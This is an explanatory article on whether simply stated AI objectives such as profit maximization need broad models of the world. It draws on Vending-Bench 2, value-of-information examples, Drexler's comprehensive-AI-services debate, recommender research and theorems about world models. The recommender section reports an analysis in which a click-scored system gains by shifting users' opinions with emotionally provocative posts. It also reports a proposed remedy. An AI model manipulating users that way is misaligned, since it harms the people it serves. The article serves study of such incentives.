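# Do narrow objectives require broad world models?

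## What is the difference between a narrow objective and a narrow world model?

In artificial intelligence, an objective is what people score a system on or tell it to achieve. A narrow objective is short to state and scored by one or a few measures. For example, "Maximize the bank balance" is four words long, and a single number measures success. A world model is information inside a system that lets it predict how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions. People use "narrow AI" for both a system with one job and a system that knows about one subject, which makes the two easy to confuse. Some people arguing about AI safety infer that a system knows little because its goal is narrow, or that its goals must be broad because it knows a great deal.

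Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests AI models with an instruction like the bank-balance one. The model runs a simulated vending machine business in San Francisco for a year, starting with $500 and paying $2 a day for its spot, and is told that only its balance at the end of the year counts. Many things affect that balance. Sales depend on price, weather, season and the day of the week. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try a bait and switch, and even the honest ones bargain hard. Deliveries run late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds.

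The same four-word objective can require less knowledge in a different setting. If the system manages a savings account at a fixed rate of interest, and can only leave the money in or take it out, it doesn't need to know anything about people. The length of an instruction doesn't indicate how much of the world affects the result.

### Objectives, models and actions

Researchers use "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) lists video generators, learned simulators and models of physical dynamics among the things called world models, and defines the term broadly as a learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Such a model can leave out most of reality, as a weather model leaves out everything irrelevant to the forecast. A broad world model covers many domains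 beyond the task's own materials, including people and institutions. The part that predicts what people think, want or do is a human model. A vending agent has a small part of a human model if it can estimate how many cans customers will buy at $3.

Some notation from reinforcement learning, the training of systems by trial and reward, helps to keep the objective apart from the world. At each moment *t* the world is in some state *s*ₜ. The system takes an action *a*ₜ, and the world moves to a new state with probability *p*(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ). A reward function *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) gives the score for that moment, and the aim is to make the expected sum of the rewards as large as possible:

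maximize E[ *r*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + *r*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + … + *r*(*s*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁) ], where the last term is the final step before time runs out.

The objective is *r*. A world model is the system's approximation of *p*, good or bad. In the vending business, *r* depends only on one figure on a bank statement, while *p* has to cover shoppers, wholesalers and the weather. A simple *r* doesn't limit how complicated *p* can be.

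A system's policy is the rule by which it picks actions, given what it has observed so far. Zhu points out that a system can learn a policy without learning an explicit model of the world, although choosing well often means capturing the relevant parts of the world implicitly. This makes it hard to say what a system "knows". A vending agent that orders less ice cream every October acts as though it knew about winter, but it may be impossible to extract a sales forecast from it. The definition above allows the information to take any form, as long as it supports predictions. A stricter definition that counted only explicit simulators would exclude many competent systems, while a looser one that counted every useful habit would make the question trivial, because any competent system would have a world model by definition.

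A system's action space is the set of things it can do. Its optimization strength is how close it comes to the best score attainable with that action space. A bounded task has limits on its scope, duration and resources, after which the system seeks nothing more. An objective can be short without being a bounded task. For example, the vending business has an end date, but its objective doesn't set a balance that counts as enough.

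### Four things that "narrow" can mean

Someone who calls a system narrow may mean that its objective is short, that little of the world affects its score, that it knows little, or that it can do little. A system that is narrow in one of these ways is often broad in another, though people tend to assume otherwise.

How much of the world affects the score depends on where the system works, as the savings account shows. But many things that affect the score aren't worth knowing about, because the system can't respond to them. Rain may cut a vending machine's sales whatever the agent does, but a forecast of rain is valuable only if the agent can act on it, say by changing its stock or prices. A relevant variable is a feature of the world whose value changes which action is best. A larger action space tends to make more variables relevant. For example, knowing which wholesaler is dishonest is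 of little use to an agent that can only set prices, but very useful to one that places its own orders.

How much a system knows is also separate from its current task, because it can have knowledge the task doesn't use or lack knowledge that would help. A system that knows a lot may still be able to do very little if it can only return a line of text to the person who asked.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates AI agents separately on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and profiles systems as different as the Go-playing program AlphaGo and Waymo's self-driving cars. It has no separate scale for how much a system knows, which is the property in dispute here. The table instead applies the four senses of "narrow" to four familiar cases.

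| Case | Objective | What affects the score | Knowledge that helps | What the system can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Short: win the game | Little: the board and the opponent's moves | Little beyond the game | Make legal moves |
| Machine translation | Short, and a bounded task | Little: the text and how readers will take it | Wide: whatever the text is about | Return a text |
| Profit | Short, with no point at which it is met | Much: customers, suppliers, rivals, regulators, weather | Wide | Whatever its owner allows: buy, sell, set prices, send messages |
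| General assistant | Open: whatever users ask for | Much | Wide | Much: write, search, run code, operate other software |

Chess is narrow in every column and the general assistant in none, so the two middle rows are more useful for seeing how the columns are related. Translation is a small task with a modest action space, and later events don't change the right translation of a sentence that has already been written. But a sentence about cricket or chemistry may be hard to translate without some knowledge of the subject. In the profit case, events affect the score much more directly. A new competitor or a cold summer changes the result while the system is still at work, and the system's own actions change what other people do next.

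### Where the question arose

The question comes out of a debate over what form advanced AI would take. Studies of superintelligence had typically pictured a single agent pursuing its own goals across every domain. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, instead pictured many AI services, each focused on a task, which together could do whatever a single agent could. He argued that strong optimization for a bounded task tends to strip out abilities the task does not need. He also argued that a system with a bounded task can safely have broad knowledge, with translation as his main example. Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, agreed that services would probably come first, but expected a single agent to outperform them at most tasks once someone could build it. Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, objected that combining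 services to perform new tasks would itself require a broad understanding of the world, and that companies would be drawn to merge their narrow systems into one with a goal like "maximise shareholder value". More recently, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, credit Drexler and argue that general capability may first appear in groups of specialized agents that pass work to one another. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats coordination among many agents as a plausible route to superintelligence.

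Drexler and Ngo both thought that some important tasks would draw on broad knowledge of the world. They disagreed about whether a system with that knowledge, and with responsibility for large tasks, would stay within bounds.

### Required, useful or acquired

"Narrow objectives need broad world models" can mean three different things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for the others.

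Saying that a narrow objective requires a broad world model can mean that no system without one could do the job to the required standard. This is a strong claim, and one good counterexample would refute it. Proofs that competent agents must contain world models bear on it directly, but the models in those proofs may be much narrower. *World Models in Pieces* (2026), for instance, requires an agent's model to be accurate only for the changes in its environment that matter to its performance.

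A weaker claim is that a broad model is useful, meaning that it raises the score. Thousands of practice runs, a good fixed rule, or a human expert whom the system can consult might also raise the score. Knowledge also takes data, computing power and running time to acquire and use. Drexler argues that developers who take these demands into account will end up with systems that lack off-task abilities. His argument gives less reason to exclude knowledge that improves performance on the task enough to justify the resources it uses, and in the profit case that could be a lot of knowledge. A good test of usefulness would compare systems that differ in little besides what they know.

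Finally, the claim can be that systems will in fact acquire a broad model, whether or not their objective requires one. This depends on how developers build AI, and Drexler's picture of AI services is out of date on this point. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written more than four years after his report ("CAIS" is short for "comprehensive AI services"), interprets Drexler as describing developers who train a new model from scratch for each task, and argues that this would be extremely wasteful. Developers instead train a general-purpose model on very broad data and then adapt it to particular tasks. In the essay's invented example, if automating each task from scratch cost $1 trillion, companies would automate tasks slowly, starting with the most profitable. If general ability cost $999 billion once and each task a further $1 billion, almost all the tasks after the first would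 be cheap to automate. A model trained this way has learned about law, cooking and family quarrels before it is given a narrow job. The models at the top of the *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, are of this kind, and could have explained a good deal about how people haggle before anyone gave them a vending machine to run.

A system can acquire knowledge that its objective does not require and cannot use. A general-purpose model still has its knowledge of French history when it plays chess. A system can also lack useful knowledge because its training data did not contain it. Drexler gives the extreme case, which is that no system could work out the contents of a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language. A system may also lose breadth it has acquired. The same essay on Drexler's model predicts that developers will compress an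 adapted model to save running costs, and will compress it most where the task allows. A translation model could lose a lot of its knowledge and still translate acceptably, while a model doing a chief executive's job might be worth keeping as general as possible.

### How well is "well"?

Testing these claims requires a standard for "pursuing the objective well." Passable, expert and near-optimal performance can require very different knowledge. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines a competent agent using two numbers. The failure rate δ, between 0 and 1, limits how far the agent's chance of achieving a goal may fall below that of an optimal agent, so a small δ means high optimization strength. The second number, *n*, is the maximum goal depth for which this guarantee holds.

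In the vending business, an agent probably needs to model more of the world to earn a high balance than to survive the year. The daily fees total $730 over the year, which is more than the starting $500, so the agent has to sell something to survive. But a fixed routine of buying one popular drink from one dependable wholesaler and adding a markup might be enough. In September 2026 the leading model, GPT-6 Astra, averaged $15,514.70 over five runs. Andon Labs reports that the best performers tend to work steadily through the whole year and get good prices, either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers. At that level, suppliers' behaviour matters. The best attainable balance would presumably depend on finer details, such as how low each supplier will go before walking away.

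Meeting a higher standard does not always require modeling more of the world, though. A chess program can improve from club strength to beating every human player by searching further ahead and evaluating positions more accurately, without learning anything about people.

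## Why would a simply stated goal call for knowledge of people and institutions?

An instruction to maximize profit mentions no people or institutions. The argument that it calls for knowledge of them anyway has five steps:

1. Many things affect the score, including what people and institutions do.
2. Some of those things also change which action is best.
3. Learning about them before acting raises the expected score.
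4. Competitors who have learned about them take the gains from anyone who hasn't.
5. So the more strongly a system pursues the objective, the more it gains from a model of people and institutions.

The conclusion is only that such a model is useful, not required. Nobody disputes the argument's first step, but competitors don't always keep what they take, and knowing a few facts about people is much less than having a model of them.

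### What a forecast is worth

Suppose a seller pays $1 per unit and must set the day's price at either $2 or $3. A nearby rival will either keep its price high or undercut, and the seller must choose before finding out which.

| Seller's price | Rival stays high | Rival undercuts | Average profit at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | Sells 100, profit $100 | Sells 90, profit $90 | $95 |
| $3 | Sells 80, profit $160 | Sells 20, profit $40 | $100 |

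Without knowing the rival's price in advance, the seller does best to charge $3, which earns $100 a day on average. Predicting that price would let the seller charge $3 when the rival stays high and $2 when it undercuts, for an average of (160 + 90) / 2 = $125, or $25 more a day.

That $25 is the value of information, which *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes as the benefit of learning how an uncertainty turns out before choosing. For a score *U*, an action *a* and an uncertain fact *X*:

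value of *X* = E[ maxₐ E(*U* | *a*, *X*) ] − maxₐ E(*U* | *a*)

The first term is the average score of someone who learns *X* and then picks the best action. The second is the average score of the best action picked without knowing *X*. If the same action is best whatever *X* is, the difference is zero. The value of information also limits how much is worth spending on it, so a seller who cares only about average profit shouldn't pay more than $25 a day for research on the rival, however good the research is.

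Suppose that rain halves all sales. A wet day then costs the seller half its profit, but a weather forecast is worth nothing because rain doesn't change which price is better. On a wet day, if the rival keeps its price high, the seller earns $80 by charging $3 and $50 by charging $2. If the rival undercuts, the seller earns $20 by charging $3 and $45 by charging $2. As on a dry day, $3 is the better choice when the seller doesn't know what the rival will do.

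The forecast becomes valuable if the product is perishable and the seller must order it the day before. Suppose the rival always keeps its price high and the seller always charges $3. The seller then sells 80 units on a dry day and 40 on a wet one, and the two are equally likely. Ordering 80 units earns $160 if the day is dry and $40 if it is wet, or $100 on average. Ordering 40 earns $80 either way. With a forecast, the seller can order the right amount each time and average $120, so the forecast is worth $20. Rain affects customers as it did before, but the seller now has to make a decision that depends on it.

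Whether a seller needs to know about institutions also depends on what the seller can decide. A flat tax on profits takes the same share at any price, so it doesn't change which price is best. Tax law becomes worth knowing once the seller can choose where to locate the business.

The value of a fact also depends on what the decision-maker can already see. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a general test, using diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. A fact can have value only if it adds information about the score beyond what the action and the decision-maker's other observations provide. In one example, a university uses a system to predict applicants' grades. Race affects which high school a student attends, and the school affects the grades, so learning an applicant's race adds information only if the system can't see the school. The test identifies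 facts that could have value, but it doesn't measure how valuable they are.

Knowledge of people often substitutes for an observation that the system can't make. If the seller could see the rival's price today, knowing the rival's plans, finances and temperament would not help it work out that price.

### Facts about competitors and models of them

In one early worked example, nearly all the valuable information was about competitors. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's 1984 *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*) describes a company bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. In some unit of money, the company's cost could be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest competing bid anything from 0 to 2. Without further information, the company's best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its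 own cost in advance would raise that profit to 28/96, while learning the lowest competing bid would raise it to 54/96.

Information about the competition is therefore worth 27 times as much as information about the company's own cost, although the range of possible values for the lowest competing bid is only twice as wide as the range for the cost. Howard explains that a company that knows the lowest competing bid can decide whether to win, by bidding just below it. If it knows only its own cost, it can avoid taking on work at a loss but can't control whether it wins.

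The exact ratio depends on the ranges Howard chose. The example also doesn't show that the company needs a model of its competitors, because the valuable fact is a single number, the competing bid. Howard joked that the result shows the value of industrial espionage, and a spy who photographed the bid would deliver the whole gain without understanding the competitor.

Without a spy, the company has to estimate. For this, a bidder mostly needs information about competitors, according to Capen, Clapp and Campbell's paper on oil lease auctions in the same collection. For each competitor, they estimate how likely it is to bid, what fraction of its own valuation it tends to bid, and how much its valuations vary. Their example with five possible competitors requires 15 numbers, which a company can work out from past auctions and its staff's judgment. These numbers form a very small human model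 that doesn't include why anyone bids.

The oil auctions also complicate the claim that competitors take the gains. In the paper's main example, ten tracts of land are worth $10 million each, the companies' estimates vary widely, and every company bids half of its own estimate. Each tract tends to go to the company that overestimated it most. A lone bidder earns a return of about 17%. The industry's overall return falls to about 14% with two bidders, 11% with four, 8% with eight and 6% with 16. The gains that companies lose as more of them bid go to the authority selling the land. Shoppers can benefit in the same way when stores compete.

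Competition can, however, raise the amount a business must earn to survive. If the seller in the first example pays $110 a day in rent, it loses $10 a day by ignoring the rival and makes $15 a day by predicting what the rival will do. The forecast, which was only useful before, is now necessary unless the seller can earn the missing $10 in a simpler way.

### How far a simple rule can go

Suppose the rival repeats its last price 90% of the time, but its price is still high on half of all days. The seller can then follow a simple rule of charging $3 if the rival's price was high yesterday and $2 if the rival undercut.

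With this rule, the seller earns an average of 0.9 × $160 + 0.1 × $40 = $148 after a high-priced day and 0.9 × $90 + 0.1 × $100 = $91 after an undercutting day. The overall average is $119.50, which covers the rent. The seller gets 78% of the gain from perfect foresight without knowing anything about what the rival is thinking.

The rule does well only because the rival's prices are steady. If the rival repeats its last price with probability *q*, the rule earns 70 + 55*q* dollars a day. When *q* is 70%, it earns $108.50, which captures about a third of the gain from foresight. Below roughly 55%, the seller would do better to ignore the rival and always charge $3. If the rival starts switching prices nine days out of ten, the rule earns only $75.50. Knowledge of the rival's business might have let the seller foresee this distribution shift. But a seller who only counted how often the rule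 failed could soon learn to expect the opposite of yesterday's price and earn $119.50 again.

A rival that reacts to the seller is harder to deal with. Say it undercuts the seller the day after the seller charges $3, and keeps its price high the day after the seller charges $2. The seller's rule settles into a four-day cycle of two days at $3 followed by two days at $2. Over those four days the seller earns $160, $40, $90 and $100, an average of $97.50. Charging $3 every day would earn $40 a day, and charging $2 every day would earn $100. A seller who understood how the rival reacts would alternate between the two prices and average $125.

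The formula for the value of information doesn't cover this case, because it assumes the seller's actions can't change the uncertain fact. Here the seller needs to predict how the rival will respond, but a table with two entries is enough, showing that the rival stays high after $2 and undercuts after $3. The table is an extreme case of a value-equivalent model, which may be wrong about most of the world but correctly predicts the score of each course of action. If the rival were also looking for patterns in the seller's prices, the table would soon become useless.

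### When a broad model is worth having

These examples all involve one or two decisions and a single competitor. A broad model becomes more valuable as the number of possible actions grows. If the seller can also sign leases, hire staff and advertise, then property law, wages and public taste also affect which action is best.

Slow feedback has a similar effect. A seller who picks a bad price finds out the same day and can change it. But trial and error is a poor way to learn about leases, because a seller who signs a five-year lease in a declining neighbourhood may take a year to notice the mistake and four more to get out of it.

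Past experience is less reliable when conditions change and opponents adapt. A seller can use the rule about yesterday's price without knowing why the rival keeps its prices steady. If the reason is a supply contract that ends in June, a seller who knows about the contract can prepare for June, while one who has only the rule will keep using it until losses mount.

One reason for a system to have a broad model, rather than learn about leases and contracts as the need arises, is that many of the events that matter are individually unlikely. Suppose there are 50 possible mishaps, such as a strike at a supplier or a new law on packaging. Each has a 2% chance of happening in a given year and would cost an unprepared seller $1,000. Knowing about any one of them is therefore worth $20 a year on average. If studying a mishap costs $50 a year, the seller should study none of them. But together they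 cost an average of $1,000 a year, and a general-purpose model that already had the knowledge could save the whole amount.

The alternatives to a broad model are fixed rules, quick feedback and knowledge that designers build in, and these often work together. In experiments, for example, pricing algorithms can learn from their own past profits while choosing among prices that a researcher has selected. An organization can also divide a task among specialists so that none of them needs to know everything.

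When designers build knowledge into a system, someone still has to understand people. Somebody had to notice that the rival's prices were steady before the seller could use the rule. A shop's software can follow a rule against paying new suppliers in advance without having a model of fraud, but whoever wrote the rule probably had one. The system can do without its own understanding for as long as the designer's remains correct.

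### Chess and Go from the rules alone

Board games provide the best-known evidence that a system can succeed without knowledge of people. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, with no human games to study. It then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned chess and the Japanese game shogi the same way and beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time.

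Programs that learned chess and Go by playing against themselves had a perfect world model, because their designers supplied the rules, which determine exactly how each move changes the board. Feedback was plentiful, since a program could play millions of games, each with a clear result, against an opponent that improved at the same rate. Neither player has hidden information, so a move that wins against the best possible reply wins against every other reply, whoever the opponent is. A model of human opponents might still help, because a program that knew an opponent's weaknesses could win some games it would otherwise draw.

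No rulebook predicts how a shop's customers will respond to a price. A developer could write a simulator of customers and let a system practise in it for millions of simulated days, as AlphaZero practised chess. The system would then depend on what the developer knew about customers, and it would learn to exploit what the simulator got wrong as well as what it got right. Chess shows that a system can become superhuman without knowing about people when the task doesn't involve them, but it is much weaker evidence about tasks that do.

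### What recommender systems learn about their users

Recommender systems choose which posts, films or products a site shows to each user. Their objective, such as getting as many clicks as possible, can be as short as chess's, but the score comes entirely from what people do. Feedback arrives within seconds from huge numbers of users, so a recommender can learn what people click on without anyone programming in knowledge of people.

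A recommender scored on clicks might also learn to change its users' opinions. Everitt and colleagues analyse a recommender whose posts affect a user's opinions, which in turn affect the user's clicks. They define an "instrumental control incentive", which a system can have over anything, such as these opinions, through which its actions affect its score. For example, if people in an emotional state click more predictably, a recommender might gain clicks by showing posts that provoke strong emotions. It wouldn't need a theory of emotion to do this, because training could reinforce whatever had led to more clicks.

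This result concerns incentives and doesn't establish how far any working recommender has shifted anyone's opinions. Users may also adapt. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which users can click less often, which changes how their opinions drift. Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the incentive by rewarding the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences, instead of actual clicks. Changing the user's opinions would then not raise the system's score.

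Clicks and purchases can take the place of an explicit model of people during training. But in 2025 and 2026, researchers who examined the internals of recommenders and similar systems found that the systems had learned information about people anyway.

Many of these systems summarize each user's history as a list of numbers, called an embedding. In *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026) used a second network to break these lists down into recognizable features, and had a language model name each feature by looking at the users who showed it most strongly. One of their datasets covered 1.8 million purchases by 5,027 American shoppers, some of whom had reported in a survey that they had recently had a child or moved house. They compressed each shopper's purchases in various categories into 128 numbers, then searched the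 features for new parents and recent movers. The shoppers at the top of the resulting rankings had reported the event 5.3 times as often as shoppers in general. With a method that compared text descriptions of the same purchases, the figure was 2.1 times.

The shopping embeddings came from simple counts, so they show what purchases reveal, not what a recommender learns. Kozaczuk and colleagues trained two recommenders to predict which films people had watched, and features inside these models picked out fans of particular kinds of film at about 2.4 to 2.5 times the base rate. The features also carried some information about users' self-reported demographic traits, which were not used in training. A method using only the films' titles did little better than chance on those traits.

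A system can contain information about people without relying on it much. Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026), in *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, trained a recommender on Amazon fashion data, using only records of which users had interacted with which products. Six of the 50 features they extracted responded mainly to women's products. Making these features 50% stronger raised the share of women's products in the recommendations from 53% to 54%, and halving them lowered it to 52%. About 97% of the recommended items stayed the same in both cases. The test covered only 50 users, and other features may have carried the same information. Alfasi and colleagues also conclude that the features represent a taste for certain kinds of women's clothing more than gender itself. *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (2025) reports more success at steering recommenders through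 features of this kind, with effects that matched the features' apparent meanings.

The recommendations reveal some of this information. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) examines how well an analyst could infer a person's age, gender and occupation from the items a system recommends to them. *SimUSER* (2025), which uses language models to simulate users, estimated people's scores on five standard personality traits from their viewing histories alone. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.279 with 10 items of history and 0.155 with 50.

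Recommenders therefore support the argument that a simple goal can call for knowledge of people. A model of people helps a system predict clicks, and training on behaviour tends to produce one even if nobody asks for it. But these models cover only tastes and habits, with traces of age, sex and major life events. A feature that identifies new parents helps predict nappy purchases, but shopping records contain nothing about what a baby is or what the law requires of its parents. None of these studies found a model of institutions, and a system that only has to choose the next film would have little use for one.

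### Using the world in place of a model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the best-known case for doing without internal models. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he argued against the traditional approach to AI, in which a program builds a symbolic description of its surroundings and reasons about that. He proposed connecting sensors closely to actions instead, because "the world is its own best model", always up to date and with nothing left out. The difficulty, he wrote, is to "sense it appropriately and often enough".

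Brooks's robots showed how much a machine could do without a map of the room. One of them, Allen, treated every echo from its sonar as a force pushing it away, stronger for nearer objects, and moved in the direction of the total push. This let it sit in the middle of a room and scurry off when someone approached. Two toy cars called Tom and Jerry chased moving objects without hitting them. Each had four sensors that could detect only whether something was within a set distance, and its whole program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates.

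A seller can use the same method. If it can check the rival's price every minute and change its own at once, it will earn the full $125 a day without forecasting anything. The rule about yesterday's price works the same way but earns less because its information is a day old.

The method works when a system can sense what matters, and can act and correct itself before much harm is done. A seller ordering perishable stock can't sense tomorrow's rain. A supplier about to go bankrupt may look the same from outside as one that isn't. A seller can try out a price and withdraw it, but it can't undo the harm from a product that poisons its customers. Knowledge of people and institutions is most valuable when the important facts are hidden or in the future and mistakes are hard to undo. The robots also relied on their designers' knowledge, because somebody had tuned each of Tom and Jerry's sensors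 to the distance at which the car should react.

Brooks expected language, expert knowledge and reasoning to be fairly simple to add once machines could move around and react to their surroundings, because evolution had spent far longer on movement and perception. But general-purpose models have since acquired language and a great deal of expert knowledge from text, without first learning to move around in the physical world.

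*General agents contain world models* addresses Brooks's claim and proves that an agent that reliably achieves a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment responds to its actions. The proof doesn't extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, and the paper shows that such an agent can choose perfectly while its choices reveal nothing about how its environment works. Allen's reflex for avoiding people is close to this case, since it responds only to what the sonar detects at that moment. The seller is harder to classify. It has to plan ahead when it orders stock or deals with a rival that reacts, but it pursues a single objective, and the proof is about agents that can pursue many.

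## What has been proved about the world knowledge a competent agent must have?

The theorem about agents that achieve many different goals is a selection theorem. A selection theorem shows that an agent that performs to a given standard must have a certain internal property. Each one assumes a particular kind of test, such as one decision under changing conditions or a long list of separate goals, and the knowledge an agent must have depends on that test.

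### The good regulator theorem

The best-known attempt at a proof is *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). It is about regulators, meaning anything that keeps outcomes steady against disturbances. For example, a cow's brain regulates the temperature of its blood, and an airport's control tower regulates traffic.

In Conant and Ashby's model, a system is in some state *S*, a regulator takes an action *R*, and the two together determine an outcome *Z*. The regulator's goal is to keep the entropy of the outcome, H(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*), low. This entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs and grows as outcomes become more varied. Conant and Ashby prove that, among the regulators that achieve the lowest possible entropy, the simplest always takes the same action in a given state.

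To prove this, suppose that in one state the regulator sometimes picks an action that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B. It could make outcomes more predictable by always choosing whichever of the two is more common overall, so it wasn't optimal. If several actions lead to the same outcome, the regulator can drop all but one, which leaves a fixed rule that assigns an action to each state.

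Conant and Ashby count any such rule as a model of the system, and they concluded that model-making was now "compulsory" rather than optional. But the rule can be trivial. John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that a regulator that just copies its input would qualify. *General agents contain world models* notes that a regulator that takes the same action in every state would also qualify. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the state of the system perfectly, so it has nothing to infer. The theorem therefore guarantees very little for a single narrow objective. For example, a system managing a savings account can follow the fixed rule "always leave the money in" without knowing what a bank is.

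Wentworth repairs the theorem by adding a memory. The regulator receives some information early, stores a summary of it, and later receives more information that determines which problem it has to solve. It stores as little as it can while still making optimal decisions. Wentworth also assumes that the possible problems are varied enough that any two different beliefs about the system call for different actions in at least one problem. Under these conditions, the summary must be equivalent to a full probability distribution over the system's possible states, given the early information.

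Suppose an analyst reads a long weather report in the morning and must make a decision in the afternoon using only brief notes. If the decision is always whether to carry an umbrella, a one-word note is enough. But if clients may ask the analyst to bet on any amount of rain at any odds, the notes must contain the probability of every amount. The analyst needs a better model in the second case because the afternoon's problem is unknown in the morning. An agent with one objective and one known decision can discard nearly all the information it receives.

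Two restatements from 2025 extend the theorem without making it much stronger on this point. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) allows the outcome to be partly random even when the state and the action are fixed. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having beliefs about its environment, even if the agent has no apparent model inside, as with many systems built by artificial life researchers. The model is then partly the observer's description of the agent, so its existence is weak evidence about how much information the agent contains.

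### One objective under many conditions

A theorem by Richens and Everitt of Google DeepMind, in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), is much closer to the profit case. They consider an agent whose objective never changes but whose surroundings do, and ask what it must have learned if it keeps its regret low under many such distribution shifts.

A competent agent must have a causal model, which records which variables influence which others and how strongly. Such a model can predict the effect of changing a variable from outside, which correlations alone can't do. For example, betting odds on an election may track a later council vote as closely as the election result does, but changing the odds wouldn't change the vote.

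Suppose an importer must order either electric or petrol scooters before a city council votes on banning petrol ones. An electric order earns $100 if the ban passes and nothing if it fails, and the payoffs for a petrol order are the reverse. A mayoral election comes first, and the challenger, who has a 65% chance of winning, favours the ban.

| Winner of the election | Chance of a ban | Average profit, electric | Average profit, petrol |
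|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | 62.5% | $62.50 | $37.50 |
| Challenger | 80% | $80 | $20 |
| Incumbent | 30% | $30 | $70 |

In ordinary conditions a perfect importer orders electric scooters. An observer who knows the payoffs learns from this only that a ban is more likely than not. Now suppose a court may cancel the vote, which would prevent a ban, and the importer knows the probability *q* that this will happen. The chance of a ban falls from 62.5% to (1 − *q*) × 62.5%, and the importer switches to petrol when it drops below 50%, which happens once *q* exceeds 20%. An observer who sees where the importer switches can calculate that the original chance was 50% / 80% = 62.5%.

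The observer can then repeat the exercise in a world where the challenger is certain to win. The importer now switches at *q* = 37.5%, so the chance of a ban is 50% / 62.5% = 80%. The observer can therefore infer from the scooter orders that the election affects the vote.

Richens and Everitt prove that this kind of reasoning can recover the whole causal structure upstream of the score, including variables the agent never observes. If the agent is optimal after every shift, the recovered model is exact. If the agent has a small regret, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to the regret, and the observer may miss some weak causal links. The exceptions need finely tuned circumstances, such as a variable that changes how widely profits vary without changing their average.

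The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The agent must do well after every possible outside change to any variable, and after every random mixture of such changes. It knows what has changed but can't practise under the new conditions. Richens and Everitt compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had some treatment, and who can't learn the treatment's effects by trying random decisions on them. The best decision must also depend on conditions, because otherwise the agent would never need to adapt.

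This theorem is the closest to the profit case because the objective stays fixed and only the world varies. One of Richens and Everitt's examples of an agent is a firm that changes its prices as supply and demand change. The importer cares only about money, but it needs to know something about local politics to keep making money when the politics change.

A real company faces far fewer shifts than the theorem assumes, though. It might do well through every recession and election it meets but fail in some strange combination of events that never occurs. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer shifts would contain a less complete causal model, but their theorem doesn't show which parts could be missing. A company can also often survive a few bad weeks while it learns what has changed, and an agent that learns on the job can start with less knowledge.

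The original theorem also excludes decisions that affect the score by changing the world. It covers the importer, whose order doesn't affect the vote, but not a shop setting a price, which affects what customers buy and what rivals charge. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this restriction. It also identifies conditions under which an observer could use one robust agent's choices to work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment. In a market, the observer could then work out good strategies for a company's rivals from the company's own behaviour.

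Richens and Everitt prove that anyone who acquires an accurate causal model of the environment for one purpose can use it to find good decisions for any other score that depends on the same variables. The importer's model would be just as useful to a campaigner trying to predict the ban. Richens and Everitt suggest that this might help explain how general competence can arise from narrow training objectives. But training data may not contain enough information to tell causes from correlations, in which case the agent will fail to adapt.

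### Many goals in one environment

*General agents contain world models* instead keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. Each goal given to the agent is a sequence of states to reach or actions to take, or a choice between such sequences. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in and can get from any state to any other. The probability that an action taken in one state leads to another state never changes.

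The proof extracts those probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals. For example, a warehouse robot might face a sticky door that opens on a fraction *P* of pushes. The robot meets its goal if it presses a green button and then at most six of its next ten pushes open the door, or if it presses a red button and then more than six do. The buttons do nothing except commit the robot to one alternative.

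If *P* is 70%, the chance of more than six openings is 65%, so a competent robot presses red. The chance of more than seven is only 38%, so the robot presses green when the observer raises the threshold from six to seven. From this switch, the observer can infer that *P* is between about 65% and 74%. With 100 pushes, the range would be about one percentage point wide. An observer can ask similar questions about every combination of a state, an action and a possible next state, and so build a complete model of how the environment responds.

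For an agent with failure rate δ and maximum goal depth *n*, the estimate *P̂* of each probability satisfies:

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With *P* = 0.5 and a failure rate δ of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 when the goal depth *n* is 11 and 0.07 when *n* is 101. Longer goals can compensate for frequent failure, since an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 also has an error of at most about 0.07 if the guarantee extends to goals of depth 1,001.

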